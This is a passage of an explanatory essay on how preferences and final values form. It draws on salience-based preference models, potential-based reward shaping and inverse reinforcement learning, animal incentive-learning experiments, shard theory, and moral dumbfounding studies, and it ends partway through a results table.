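Suppose the café has a sweet, unhealthy cake and a healthy one that isn't sweet. When both properties are salient, she prefers the healthy cake, because "healthy" ranks above "sweet". If only sweetness is salient, the first cake counts as "sweet" and the second as "neither", so she prefers the first. Her preference has reversed, although the weighing relation hasn't changed.

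The obvious alternative is that she has learned something, as the walker at the ditch did when she saw the bear, but Dietrich and List think new information can't explain every case. A man fighting an alcohol addiction may stay out of a bar because he foresees that once inside, he will give in to the appeal of wine. He doesn't expect to learn anything new about wine. People also switch back and forth between preferences as their surroundings change, and it would be strange if they kept learning and unlearning the same facts.

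The model rules out some patterns of preference, though critics might suspect that it can explain any choice by saying that some other property has become salient. If the customer starts to care whether cakes are vegan, and neither of the two cakes is, that alone can't change which one she prefers. If at most three yes-or-no properties can be salient at once, she can't sort a counter full of cakes into more than eight ranks. A fuller test would need a theory of which situations make which properties salient.

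The weighing relation looks like a candidate for the bottom layer, but the model only assumes that it is stable. Suppose a woman first thinks about how hens live when she is thirty. Perhaps her weighing relation already favoured eggs from well-kept hens when she was ten, and the property had never been salient to her. Or perhaps she came to care about hens at thirty. Dietrich and List mention that people take on a weighing relation "in the first place", but their model doesn't cover how or when this happens.

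Dietrich and List also show that the same choices fit a different description. We can say that the customer has permanent preferences between cakes as she perceives them and that her perception changes, instead of saying that her preferences between cakes change. Someone who can't tell a caffè latte from an Australian flat white will be indifferent between them until he learns the difference. Dietrich and List think the choice between the two descriptions is partly "in the eye of the beholder", and that we may need psychology to decide it.

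Schwarz, in *Dietrich and List on reasons*, raises a related problem. Suppose you prefer coffee to peppermint tea because of the taste, and the coffee comes in red cups and the tea in blue ones. A model in which you care only about the colour of the cup would correctly predict that you will take the coffee. To rule it out, we need to know what makes taste, rather than colour, the salient property, and Schwarz finds no informative answer in Dietrich and List. The natural answer is that taste is your reason for choosing the coffee, but then we have to know your reasons before we can use the model.

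Here we could find out by swapping the cups. But some pairs of descriptions predict the same actions no matter how we rearrange a person's surroundings.

### Two reward functions for one trip to the shop

The clearest examples come from reinforcement learning, in which programs learn by trial and error. A reward function gives the program a number for each step, and the program learns to maximize the total. Later rewards count for less. If the discount factor γ is 0.9, a reward of 1 counts as 0.9 one step away and 0.81 two steps away.

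Programmers often give a learning program extra rewards for progress, which can go wrong. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out when adding such rewards is safe. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a lecture on their paper, describes a program learning to ride a simulated bicycle. It earned a reward for riding towards its goal and received no penalty for riding away, so it rode in circles near the starting point.

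Ng and colleagues proved that the best course of action stays the same if the extra reward for a step from situation s to situation s′ has the form

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here Φ, called a potential, is any rule that gives each situation a number. The program gains reward when it moves to a situation with a higher number and loses reward when it moves to one with a lower number.

Yudkowsky's trip to the shop for chocolate makes a simple example. A decider starts at home, can go to the shop, and can eat chocolate there, which ends the story. Eating earns 1 and nothing else earns anything. Let γ be 0.9, and let Φ be 1 at the shop and 0 everywhere else. The rewards then change as follows:

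| Step | Old reward | Extra reward | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home to shop | 0 | 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Eating at the shop | 1 | 0.9 × 0 − 1 = −1 | 0 |
| Waiting in the shop | 0 | 0.9 × 1 − 1 = −0.1 | −0.1 |
| Shop to home | 0 | 0.9 × 0 − 1 = −1 | −1 |

Under the old rewards, the decider wants chocolate and goes to the shop to get it. The new rewards make it look as if the decider wants to be at the shop and gets nothing from chocolate. In both cases, the best plan is to go to the shop and eat. From home, that plan is worth 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 with the old rewards and 0.9 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.9 with the new ones, while staying at home is worth 0.

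The second decider still eats once it reaches the shop, even though eating is worth 0, because waiting is worth less. Each step of waiting has a reward of −0.1, so with discounting, an endless wait is worth −0.1 / (1 − 0.9) = −1. Eating is therefore better by 1, the same difference as under the old rewards, where eating was worth 1 and waiting 0.

Along any route, the decider gains some reward from Φ when it enters a situation and loses the same amount, with the same discount, when it leaves. If the potentials can't grow without limit, the extra rewards eventually cancel except for −Φ(start), and the decider can't change where it started. The extra rewards therefore add the same amount to the value of every plan. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* concludes that no plan can do better by going round in circles, which was the problem in the bicycle example.

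A person who wants something only as a means will usually drop it when an easier route to the end appears, or when it no longer leads there. Changing the route doesn't tell the two deciders apart, though. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) points out that the cancelling doesn't depend on where any action leads. If somebody delivers the chocolate to the decider's home, eating it there is worth 1 with either set of rewards, so both deciders give up going to the shop. If the shop runs out of chocolate, going there and back is worth 0 with the old rewards. With the new ones, arriving is worth 0.9 and leaving is worth 0.9 × (−1), which also add up to 0.

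Behaviour does rule out many other descriptions. A decider that earned a reward of 0.9 every time it reached the shop, and lost nothing by leaving, would do best to walk back and forth for ever, which would be worth about 4.7, compared with 1.8 for going once and eating. Ng and colleagues showed that, apart from multiplying all the rewards by a positive number, any change that isn't of their form can alter the best plan in some surroundings. So their theorem doesn't support calling every value a means to whatever one likes.

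Changing the route can also help an observer identify rewards that attach to an action instead of its result. Suppose that one decider earns 0.9 for setting out towards the shop and another earns 0.9 for arriving. They behave the same way while the road is open. If a flood closes the road and always forces them back home, the first will keep setting out, but the second will not. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) considers rewards that attach to actions. An observer still can't identify these rewards completely from behaviour in any one environment, however much they see. But the hidden part depends on where actions lead, so a new environment can expose it.

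*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) proved that an observer can work out the rewards of a certain kind of decider, up to a constant, from its behaviour in sufficiently different environments or under two different discount factors. The second method would distinguish our two deciders. Suppose there is a biscuit at home, and eating it is worth 0.7 and ends the story. With γ at 0.9, the trip is worth 0.9 to both deciders, so they both go to the shop. If γ drops to 0.5, making both much less patient, and the rewards in the table stay the same, the trip is worth only 0.5 to the first decider, who stays at home and eats the biscuit. The trip is still worth 0.9 to the second, because its reward comes on arrival, so it still goes to the shop. To try this on a person, though, we would have to change her patience without changing anything she values.

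Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, showed that for common learning methods, watching someone learn is no more help than watching what she does afterwards. Suppose one learner gets the new rewards and at first expects nothing from any action. A second gets the old rewards, but starts out expecting anything it does at the shop to be worth 1. When they first reach the shop, the first learner gets an unexpected reward of 0.9. The second gets no reward, but now expects 1 at the next step, which is worth 0.9 today. Both raise their estimate of the value of going to the shop by the same amount. If they have the same experiences and choose by comparing the expected values of their actions, they will keep behaving alike as they learn. An observer couldn't tell whether a learner liked the shop or had started with unusually high expectations of what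 happens there.

Other kinds of evidence may still help us choose between the two descriptions. We could read the rewards in a program's code, and we can ask a person why she is going to the shop. If we take rewards to be feelings, the new rewards imply that she is delighted to reach the shop, feels nothing when she eats, and suffers a pang if she leaves without eating. Few people would recognise themselves in this, but her mood may lift at the shop door merely because she expects chocolate, so we can't always tell what someone is enjoying from when she enjoys it. Spoiling the chocolate, as psychologists have done with animals' food, wouldn't separate the two descriptions if it lowered the reward for eating by the same amount in both.

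The old rewards also give a simpler description, using one number instead of the several that the new ones need, which is a reason to prefer them. But on Tenen's account, a person's reasons determine what she values, and the simplest summary of her choices might not match those reasons.

### Ends that people adopt for a purpose

The woman in the new town took up football because she wanted more enjoyable Saturdays. A hedonist would say that enjoyment was her end all along, but she might reply that her wish for it explains only how she came to care about the team. In "Choosing Ends" (1994), the philosopher David Schmidtz called purposes like hers maieutic ends, from the Greek word for midwifery. A person achieves a maieutic end by coming to have other ends. A student who wants to settle on a career, for example, may do so by becoming devoted to medicine. She will then treat patients to make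 them well, with little thought of her wish to settle on a career.

Frankfurt argued in "On the Usefulness of Final Ends" (1992) that everyone has a purpose of this kind. Final ends are useful because they give people something to work at. People who cared about nothing for its own sake would have nothing worth doing, and their lives would be empty. Frankfurt added that working toward an end can be valuable to a person partly because it gives her something useful to do. This gives people a reason to prefer some final ends to others. A man who cared only about something he could get by pressing a button would have very little to do afterward, whereas raising a child can occupy him for decades.

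The football fan couldn't decide to care who won, any more than the father could decide to want a garden gnome. But she could buy a ticket, learn the players' names and see whether she came to care.

If the fan still valued the team only as a means to company and fun, she would have no reason to follow it once she had plenty of both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a medical example of a superfluous means. A doctor is certain to give a patient one drug, which will relieve his pain. If she also gave him a second drug, it would cancel the first drug's effect and then combine with that drug to relieve the pain in another way. The second drug would help to cause the relief, yet the doctor seems to have no reason to give it, however cheap it is. Now suppose that after five years the fan has many friends, none of whom likes football, and an invitation for every Saturday. She no longer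 needs the team for company or fun, but she is still upset when it loses and still looks up the score when she is abroad. Her original purpose doesn't explain this, and the simplest explanation is that the team has become a final value for her.

A value's usefulness can depend on a person not holding it for its usefulness. Someone who spent each match checking whether she was having more fun than she would have at the cinema probably wouldn't enjoy it much. A hedonist who understood this would have good reason to care about other things for their own sake, and if he succeeded, he would no longer fit the hedonist's theory.

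Her original purpose may still have some influence. In the 1980s, the philosopher Peter Railton described what he called a sophisticated hedonist, who cares about friends and projects for their own sake but would change his way of life if he thought another would make him happier. The fan might be similar, in that she doesn't go to matches in order to be happy but would stop going if football were making her whole life miserable. A defender of the layered view could say that happiness is then her bottom layer, since it determines which of her other values she keeps. That may be true in the order of revision, but it doesn't follow that she values the team as a means to happiness. She can value the team for its own sake on condition that it doesn't ruin her life, just as the collector valued Lincoln's pen for its own sake provided it was genuine.

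## How learning turns means into ends

The football fan set out to acquire a new end, but people also come to value a means for its own sake without planning to. John Stuart Mill's main example was money. At first, coins are no more desirable than shiny pebbles, and people want them only for what they buy. Yet a miser may want money more than anything he could spend it on, and even more as his other desires fade. Mill explained this by association in *Utilitarianism* (1863). Money helps people get so many pleasant things that the thought of having it becomes pleasant too. He gave a similar account of virtue. Nobody wants to be honest at first, but honesty brings people pleasure and protects them from pain, and in time they may love it for itself.

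Mill wanted to prove that happiness is the only thing desirable as an end. He held that the only evidence that something is desirable is that people desire it, so he had to show that they never desire anything but happiness. But he admitted that some people want money and virtue for their own sake. He answered that these things can begin as mere means to a person's happiness and become parts of it.

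In *Hedonism*, a chapter of his *Principia Ethica* (1903), G. E. Moore accused Mill of a "naked and glaring contradiction." Mill is hard to defend if happiness is just pleasure and the absence of pain, as he says elsewhere, because a pile of coins isn't a pleasure. He might have meant that the miser wants the pleasure of owning the coins. He does say that nobody would love virtue for itself if having it gave no pleasure and lacking it gave no pain. But as Butler argued about revenge, owning the coins may please the miser only because he already wants them.

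Moore's objection damages Mill's proof but not his psychology. A man can begin by wanting money for what it buys and end up wanting it for itself, whatever we say about his happiness. Mill was glad of this. He thought life would be poor with only the pleasures people start with, because acquired pleasures last longer and can fill more of a life.

He also noticed that people may begin doing something because they desire something, then continue out of habit when they no longer want to do it. A woman of settled good character, for example, may go on keeping her promises when doing so no longer gives her pleasure. So when someone persists with a means after its purpose has gone, she may have come to want it for its own sake, or she may just be used to doing it.

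### Motives that outlive their purpose

The psychologist Allport (1937) argued in *The Functional Autonomy of Motives* that most adult motives no longer depend on whatever produced them. He was opposing theories that traced every motive to a few instincts. William McDougall, for example, thought that a mother's care for her children, an old man's philanthropy and a collector's enthusiasm for bric-a-brac all drew their energy from one parental instinct. Allport agreed that adult motives grow out of earlier ones, but thought the connection was only historical, just as a grown tree is no longer fed by the seed it came from.

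One of his examples is a young woman who has a child she doesn't want. She looks after him because she fears the law and the neighbours, and perhaps hopes that he will support her when she is old. Years later he is a criminal who takes her money. The neighbours now criticise her for indulging him, the law no longer requires her to look after him, and he will clearly never support her. But she stands by him. This is a better example than the miser, because the things that first made her look after her son now give her reasons to abandon him.

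Allport also cited experiments on rats. In one, a researcher painted the animals' ears with collodion, a liquid that dries to a film, and repainted them four days later. A month after the experiment began, a microscope showed no irritation, but the rats were still cleaning their ears far more than usual. In another experiment, rats that had learned a long, difficult route to a goal kept using it for a while even after learning a short, easy one. These examples are weaker because a rat may keep cleaning a healed ear without wanting to, just as the man at the airport spends three hours there without wanting to.

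McDougall had already objected to an earlier version of the theory. If a means can become a motive through practice, he asked, why don't people feel an ever stronger urge to walk or get dressed? They practise these things every day, yet usually do them only for some further purpose. Allport thought this was a good objection, but replied that a skill motivates people only while they are still acquiring it. A small child may put on her socks for fun and lose interest once it is easy. A scholar or a craftsman never finishes learning, so the interest can last for life.

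This explains the craftsman quite well, but not another of Allport's examples, a city-dweller who longs for the hills where he grew up, since he isn't trying to get better at anything. Allport's opponents can also use this explanation. If people generally like to improve at things, the craftsman has been getting that satisfaction all along, and his work may still be a means to it.

### Ruling out a hidden reward

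Allport describes a sailor who first loved the sea because it earned him a living. He is now a wealthy banker and longs for the sea more than ever. He no longer needs a sailor's wages, but he may miss the fresh air, his old friends and the satisfaction of handling a boat well, in which case the sea is still a means, although to something new. Or he may not have been to sea since he became rich, and would find if he went back that he had only liked being paid. Or he may drive to the harbour every Sunday out of habit, without feeling anything when he gets there.

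To show that the sea had become a final value for him, we would have to take away whatever it used to bring him, make sure he knew this was gone, and see whether he still wanted the sea. We would have to rule out any other benefit as the reason. He should also be willing to do something new to get to the sea, such as learning to drive a different sort of boat, since a habit would only make him repeat what he had done before.

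Nobody could do all of this to a banker, but psychologists have done much of it to rats.

### What a rat expects from its dinner

Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine trained hungry rats in a cage with a lever and a chain. One earned them food pellets and the other earned them sugar water. The researchers then made the rats thirsty instead of hungry and let them press and pull without any reward, which psychologists call testing in extinction. The rats can't taste either reward during the test, so what they do depends on what they already expect.

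A thirsty rat has more use for sugar water than for dry pellets. But according to *The positive valence system, adaptive behaviour and the origins of reward*, a 2022 review, thirsty rats worked harder for sugar water than for pellets only if they had previously drunk it while thirsty. The others had apparently never learned that it was especially good for thirst. Psychologists call it incentive learning when an animal finds out by experience how much something is worth to it in a particular bodily state.

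Hunger works the same way. *Animal emotion* describes a 1992 experiment in which Balleine trained well-fed rats to press a lever for either high-protein pellets or a carbohydrate solution. Making the rats hungry increased their pressing only if they had already tried the food while hungry. *On the origin of the reward function* (Rigoli, 2025) describes the reverse case, in which hungry rats learned to press a lever for food and some were then allowed to eat until they were full. While pressing produced no food, the full rats pressed as often as the hungry ones. When pressing produced food again, the full rats gave up after a few tries. *Orbital frontal cortex updates state-induced value change for decision-making* (2018) reports incentive learning in mice too, though some of its groups had only five animals.

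Balleine and Dickinson also made rats ill after they had drunk sugar water. When the researchers tested them without delivering any sugar water, only the rats that had tasted it again after getting ill worked less for it.

In *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment*, Steven Byrnes, who writes about the neuroscience of motivation, describes something similar in his children. He says that when they miss a meal, they become grumpy rather than hungry, and that their first bite astonishes them.

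These results weaken some of Allport's evidence. He saw functional autonomy in rats that had learned a habit while hungry and kept it up after eating all they could. But a full rat may press a lever because it expects the food to taste as good as it did before. If so, it is mistaken about a means, as the banker would be if he had forgotten how cold the sea was.

With enough training, mistaken expectations become a less likely explanation for why rats keep pressing the lever. *Motivational control after extended instrumental training* reports that the effect of letting rats taste the food again while full depended on how much they had practised pressing the lever. Iguchi, Lin and colleagues (2017), in *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning*, found that after extensive training, making the food less valuable no longer changed how much rats pressed. These rats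 seem to have formed a habit of the kind Mill described. But neither a mistaken expectation nor a habit shows that a rat has come to value pressing levers.

### The salt lever

If animals always had to learn by experience what was good for them, a rat that was short of salt for the first time wouldn't look for any. Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, tested this with twelve rats that had never been short of salt. Each time a metal lever came out of the wall with a distinctive sound, a tube then squirted water about three times as salty as the sea into the rat's mouth. The rats learned to turn away from the lever, and some pressed themselves against the opposite wall. A second lever came before a squirt of sugar water, and the rats approached and nibbled it. A third lever was followed by neither.

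After at least fifty pairings, Robinson and Berridge gave the rats injections that produced the brain signals of a severe salt shortage. The next day they presented the levers without any squirts. Salt that concentrated had always disgusted the rats, but they went to the salt lever the first time it appeared, and sniffed and nibbled it. They pressed it more than ten times as much as on any earlier day. Their behaviour towards the other two levers hardly changed, so the injections hadn't just made them more excitable.

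When the squirts resumed later that day, the rats responded to the salty water with the tongue and paw movements they usually made for sweet things. A few days later, their sodium levels had returned to normal and the lever attracted them much less, although they hadn't tasted such salty water since the day of the test.

The rats' past experience of the lever was entirely bad, so a simple running average of how things had turned out can't explain why they approached it. Robinson and Berridge use a formula from earlier work that adds a term for the state of the body. Leaving out anything expected later, it is roughly

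value now = learned value + log κ

Here κ (kappa) stands for the effect of the animal's current state. In an ordinary state κ is 1, its logarithm is 0, and the learned value stays the same. Suppose the salt lever's learned value is −3. If the shortage of salt raises κ to about 148, its natural logarithm is 5, and the lever is now worth 2. But κ can't apply to everything, or the third lever would have gone from 0 to 5 and the rats would have rushed to that one as well. They must have remembered which lever meant salt.

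*Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning* (Dayan and Berridge, 2014) draws this conclusion. It distinguishes between storing a number for how good or bad a cue has been and storing what the cue predicts. A stored number would have kept the rats away from the lever until they had better experiences with it. If the rats instead expected saltiness, their brains could work out its value in their present condition.

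It is not obvious why thirsty rats couldn't do the same for sugar water. Salt may be unusual. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* (2019) says it is the only food its researchers know of that can punish an animal in one bodily state and reward it in another. But that can't be the whole explanation, because Robinson and Berridge mention earlier experiments in which rats short of salt failed to repeat actions that had previously earned it. They think the difference is whether there is a distinct cue that can itself become attractive. Dayan and Berridge suggest that when rats choose actions, they may rely on memories of how the results felt.

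Byrnes emphasises timing. The salt lever stayed out for eight seconds and the squirt came as soon as it retracted, whereas a rat that wanted sugar water had to press a lever, walk to a dispenser and push open its flap. In Balleine's 1992 experiment, rats that had learned to press the lever while hungry still pressed it when full, but did not open the flap. Byrnes imagines a rat setting off for its food and then wondering what it is doing. Later work found that incentive learning had a slight effect on actions with almost immediate results and a larger effect on earlier steps.

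Together, these experiments suggest that rats have an innate response to salt, which depends on the state of their bodies, and learned expectations about what leads to salt. The innate response can reverse the value of a learned cue within seconds, but it has less influence on an action several steps away from the reward.

The response comes first causally, but it doesn't give salt a fixed value. It follows a fixed rule, roughly that salt is good when the body is short of it and that too much is bad otherwise. People can similarly keep new facts from changing a judgment by writing those facts into it as conditions. The rat may always have valued a healthy level of sodium, or it may only want whatever tastes good at the time. Helping to maintain that level isn't enough to show that the rat values it, because kidneys do the same and nobody thinks they have values.

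### A light worth working for

The salt lever and the thirsty rats don't show that a means has become an end. Rigoli discusses an experiment by Parkinson and colleagues that comes closer and meets most of the conditions we set for the banker. Rats first learned that a visual cue came before sugar water. The researchers then made the rats ill after they drank it, so they no longer wanted it. Finally, the researchers gave the rats a lever that produced only the cue, and the rats pressed it.

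The rats hadn't learned to press this lever for sugar water, so an old habit of pressing doesn't explain their behaviour. They had also lost their taste for what the cue used to predict. Rigoli concludes that they wanted the cue for its own sake. He calls a cue like this an acquired reward, and thinks people acquire many of their ends in a similar way.

Experiments by Robert Rescorla suggest that a cue further from the food may be even more independent of it. He taught animals that a visual cue meant food, then that a tone meant the visual cue, without giving any food with the tone. After he made the food less valuable, the animals stopped responding to the visual cue but still responded to the tone. If human values work like this, those that began as means to other acquired values should depend least on the original rewards. For example, a woman may have learned to want good marks because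 they pleased her parents, then a tidy desk because it helped her get good marks. At fifty, she may no longer care about marks but still be unable to work at a messy desk.

Rigoli points out that nobody has yet tested whether animals would work to hear the tone after the food lost its value. The tone might just trigger a learned response, without the animals wanting to hear it.

A hidden reward could also remain in the experiment with the visual cue. Dayan and Berridge suggest that with long training, an animal's idea of what a cue predicts may become less specific. They compare this to smelling food as you pass a building near lunchtime and feeling hungry without knowing what is cooking. Perhaps the rats no longer expected the sugar water that had made them ill but still vaguely expected something tasty. If so, they still wanted the cue as a means, though not to any particular food. A vague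 expectation is harder to rule out than a specific one, since the researchers would have to make every tasty thing unappealing.

But a reward this vague may not be very different from no reward at all. The banker might say that the sea always made him feel that something good was going to happen. If he could never say what, and still felt this after many years in which it never happened, it would be odd to insist that he wanted the sea only as a means to that good thing.

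### What keeps a learned value going

In *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), Quintin Pope and Alex Turner suppose that a baby's brain begins with simple innate reward circuits, such as one that responds to sugar. When a toddler happens to pick up a carton of juice and drink from it, the reward strengthens whatever in her brain led her to do so. After this happens many times, seeing juice makes her reach for it. As she learns more about the world, the same influence may get her to ask for juice or look in the fridge.

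Pope and Turner call such an influence a shard. A person has many shards, which become active in different situations. A man may be generous with friends and bargain hard at work, without a single formula for how much other people matter. When he makes a plan, the active shards push for or against it. They don't push for reward itself; the toddler's shard gets her to look for juice, and she doesn't need to know or care that her brain has a circuit for sugar.

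The theory can explain how a means becomes an end. The sailor's wages rewarded him for going to sea, which built up an influence in favour of the sea that can still move him when he no longer needs the wages. Dayan and Berridge call some learned values "free-floating" because the brain stores how good something has been without storing why. Yudkowsky likewise doubted that people's minds record how they came to hold their values.

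Byrnes's account also combines innate circuits with learning. He distinguishes a part of the brain that learns a model of the world and makes predictions from what he calls the Steering Subsystem, which contains fixed circuits in the hypothalamus and brainstem. The Steering Subsystem has almost no information about the world. It only receives predictions, such as that the mouth is about to taste salt, and responds to them according to the state of the body. When the rats became short of salt, the same prediction produced a different response.

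On Byrnes's account, two sorts of prediction matter. One sort is about specific bodily reactions, such as salivating or a racing heart, and fades quickly if the cause is more than a few seconds or steps away. The other is about how good things are in general, and it can reach much further. Byrnes gives the example of someone whose crush has agreed to go out with them once they find a proper job. Two months later, they are checking the spelling in a job application. Their heart isn't racing, but checking the spelling seems worthwhile because it could lead to romance.

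Pope and Turner agree with Byrnes that innate rewards shape learned values, but they differ on how much those values still depend on the innate circuits. For Pope and Turner, reward matters mainly because of the values it has already shaped. For Byrnes, the innate circuits keep evaluating what a person is thinking about, so they can always correct a learned value. However, he allows that a prediction that something is good can sometimes determine how good the brain takes it to be. A learned value could then last a long time with little innate support.

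The salt experiment fits Byrnes's account better than shard theory. If learned influences alone had guided the rats, they would have avoided the lever until they had good experiences with salt. Pope and Turner could reply that rats, like people, also have innate appetites that act alongside their shards. Shard theory would predict that full rats keep pressing the lever for food, but Byrnes can explain this too, since pressing the lever was several steps away from eating. The visual cue that kept its value after the sugar water lost it is better evidence that learned values can become independent of the rewards that produced them.

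The theories are much harder to tell apart for something like good workmanship. Suppose a joiner sands the back of a drawer that no customer will ever see. Shard theorists could say that praise and wages once rewarded careful work, and that he now just cares about it. Byrnes could say that an innate response still supports his care, perhaps a response to the thought of another joiner opening the drawer. Rigoli finds good evidence that humans have innate social motives, because very young children in every culture studied seek closeness and cooperation with adults. If we could switch off the joiner's response to other people's opinions, Byrnes's explanation predicts that his standards would gradually slip, while shard theory allows them to last.

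Rigoli adds that people can also acquire ends without being rewarded themselves, by adopting the ends they see others pursue. He calls this imitative incentive learning. The joiner may have picked up his standards by watching the man who trained him, before anybody praised his work. Rigoli suggests that this ability evolved because it helps people learn from one another and cooperate.

Rigoli also uses "reward function" more broadly than Byrnes would. In his account, acquired rewards become part of the function that guides a person's decisions, so the function changes as the person learns. Byrnes would count many of these as learned predictions of a reward that innate circuits supply. Their disagreement is therefore partly about words and partly about whether those predictions would eventually disappear if the innate rewards stopped.

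### Comparing old values to old genes

In the mid-2020s, Richard Ngo, who writes about artificial intelligence and the theory of agency, used a comparison with genes to argue that the distinction between terminal and instrumental goals is confused. Plants can hardly do without the genes for chlorophyll, so these genes seldom change. We could call them evolution's terminal genes and say that the others exist to pass them on. This would even predict some things correctly, because other genes do tend to evolve in ways that help plants with chlorophyll reproduce.

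But evolution has no special attachment to chlorophyll. Its genes came early, and so many later ones depend on them that it would be difficult to replace them without breaking something. Ngo thinks human values are similar. Children start with a few values and find ways of satisfying them. Those ways harden into values of their own, and people then find ways of satisfying these. He thinks we can describe the result by asking which goals have power over which others and which are easiest to replace, without calling any of them terminal. (He also has views about how people should develop their goals.)

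A woman who became a nurse because she wanted her mother's approval might fit this description. By fifty, she has chosen her friends, her town and her husband partly because of nursing. Giving it up would disrupt much of her life, whatever she now thinks of her mother's approval.

This explains well why some values are hard to revise, but not what she values for its own sake. Nursing might bore her, and she might stay only because her whole life depends on it. It would then be among her hardest values to revise, even though she valued it only as a means. The oldest values also aren't always the most deeply embedded. The adult who gave up sugar in her tea easily overruled one of her first likings. Similarly, one of Ngo's readers recalled that the stages of embryonic development that evolution has changed least may be in the middle rather than at the beginning.

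Another reader pointed out that many people never grow to love their jobs, even after decades of wages. Association therefore isn't always enough to turn work into an end. The work may be too unpleasant, or the wages may come too long after it. Allport's reply to McDougall suggests that people are more likely to come to love a job they can keep getting better at. None of these explanations would show that means generally become ends, but Ngo needs only the weaker claim that they often do.

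The same reader noted that people sometimes love a thing the first time they try it. A girl who goes to a climbing wall because her cousin has a spare ticket may want to do nothing else by the time she gets home. Climbing was never a means to anything for her, so Ngo's account of values that grow out of earlier strategies doesn't cover her love of it. Climbing may have appealed to her at once because of innate likings for movement and novelty, much as salt appealed to the rats.

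Another objection is that only instrumental goals depend on beliefs, as the decision to give penicillin did in Yudkowsky's example. So we still need the distinction between instrumental and terminal goals to explain why new information changes some goals but not others, and why only some goals can rest on a mistaken belief.

As it stands, this objection goes too far, because the collector's love of Lincoln's pen depended on his belief that the pen was genuine, yet it wasn't instrumental. Instrumental goals depend on beliefs about what a thing will lead to. A rough test of whether a means has become an end is therefore whether someone still pursues it after they stop believing it will lead to what they originally wanted. Allport's mother passes this test, because she still stood by her son after she had stopped believing that he would ever support her. The man at the airport would pass too,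 but he sees no point in arriving so early, whereas she would probably say that her son was worth the trouble.

Some readers preferred to compare a person's goals to an organisation. The founders hire people to help them, and those people hire others. The company usually dismisses anyone who stops being useful, but some become too powerful for the founders to remove, and occasionally the staff force out a founder. One reader gave the example of a man who has valued honesty for its own sake since childhood and now has a job in which lying pays. After some moral reasoning, he decides that honesty was only ever a means to doing good, and he begins to deceive people for what he believes is the greater good. Mill thought people came to love honesty because of what it brought them, but this man loved it first and is now honest only when it's useful.

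## How stable adults' values prove when tested

The man whose job rewarded lying gave up a value he had held since childhood. Psychologists and sociologists have tried to find out how readily adults do this by arguing with people about their moral judgments, secretly altering their answers, pointing out conflicts among their values, and asking them the same questions years apart.

### Judgments that outlast their reasons

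In *Moral dumbfounding*, Björklund, Haidt and Murphy (2000) reported what happened when an interviewer rebutted the reasons that about thirty University of Virginia students gave for their moral judgments. In one story, an adult brother and sister have sex once while on holiday. They use two kinds of contraception, enjoy it, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. Most of the students said this was wrong, and the interviewer then played devil's advocate. If a student mentioned birth defects, the interviewer brought up the contraception, and if a student said the pair would be hurt, the interviewer replied that nobody had been.

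Many students ran out of reasons but kept their judgment. Haidt and his colleagues called this moral dumbfounding, "the stubborn and puzzled maintenance of a moral judgment without supporting reasons". The share of students who thought the siblings had done nothing wrong rose from 20% at the start to 32% by the end. *The causal cognition of wrong doing* describes how the researchers expected the same reaction to a story about cannibalism, and to requests to drink juice that had touched a sterilised cockroach or to sign away one's soul. For comparison, they included a story about a man who has to steal to save his wife's life, which they expected students to reason about calmly.

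A dumbfounded student seems to have run out of reasons for her judgment, yet she keeps it, at least for the length of an interview. The judgment may still not be basic in Sen's sense, which depends on what she would judge if she believed the new facts. The interviewer kept removing facts that might have supported her judgment, but she may not have believed that the siblings came to no harm.

Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015), in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, checked whether students believed the story. They asked 24 undergraduates to rate how believable parts of it were, from 0 (not at all) to 100. The average was 83 for the siblings keeping their secret, but only about 25 for their relationship not suffering and 20 for there being no bad consequences for them or those close to them. Every student rated at least one part below 41.

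In a second study, Royzman and colleagues interviewed 28 students, of whom 21 disapproved. Nineteen of the 21 heard the case against their judgment, and none changed their minds. Fifteen of the 21 chose the statement that they had no strong reason but just felt it was wrong, most of them after hearing the counterargument, so they counted as dumbfounded by the original standard. But when the interviewer asked what they believed, all 21 still expected bad consequences.

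The students had even dropped reasons that the counterargument didn't refute. Some had said that the siblings could have harmed themselves, which is true even if no harm occurred, just as a drunk driver who gets home safely has still done something dangerous. The interviewer pointed out such inconsistencies to 17 students, who all agreed that they shouldn't have withdrawn these reasons. Most explained that they had felt pressed to, or had thought they were supposed to answer as if no harm were possible.

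In their third study, Royzman and colleagues searched a group of 53 students for people who really had no reason to object. Fourteen believed that the siblings had come to no harm and that breaking a moral norm for fun is wrong only if it harms someone. Four of them had nevertheless said that the siblings' behaviour was not OK. In follow-up interviews, one of the four changed her mind about the siblings. Another kept his or her judgment and gave up the principle that only harm matters. A third said he had only been reporting what society thinks. The fourth admitted that his views were inconsistent but kept them all, so Royzman and colleagues counted one dumbfounded person in 53.

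The two women who resolved the inconsistency did what the coherence view says people can do. Each noticed that a principle conflicted with a particular judgment, and one gave up the principle while the other gave up the judgment.

### Whether anyone is really dumbfounded

A group led by Cillian McHugh thought this count was too low. In *Searching for moral dumbfounding* (2017), McHugh, McGann and colleagues had repeated the original interviews and found that people admitted to having no reason 17% of the time. When participants answered on a computer, with no interviewer to please or resist, the rate was 20% in a college sample and 16% in an online one.

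In a later paper, *Reasons or rationalizations*, McHugh, McGann and colleagues objected that people may endorse a reason that has nothing to do with their judgment. They imagine a man who turns down a swim because getting changed and dried is too much effort. His friend adds that a surfing competition will have made the place crowded, and the man says, "Yeah exactly!" He agrees with the reason, but it isn't why he stayed at home. Similarly, students who tick a box saying that the siblings might suffer may have condemned them for some other reason, or for none. Of the 22 people in their first study who concluded that the siblings had done nothing wrong, 12 had endorsed a reason for condemning them.

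They therefore set aside only people who endorsed a reason and had also written it down themselves before anyone suggested it. In a stricter version, people who cited harm also had to apply the same principle elsewhere, for instance by condemning boxing and contact sports. The results for their largest sample, of 502 people recruited online, depended on whom they set aside:

| People set aside | People left | Of these, admitted having no reason |
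|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 502 | 88 (18%) |
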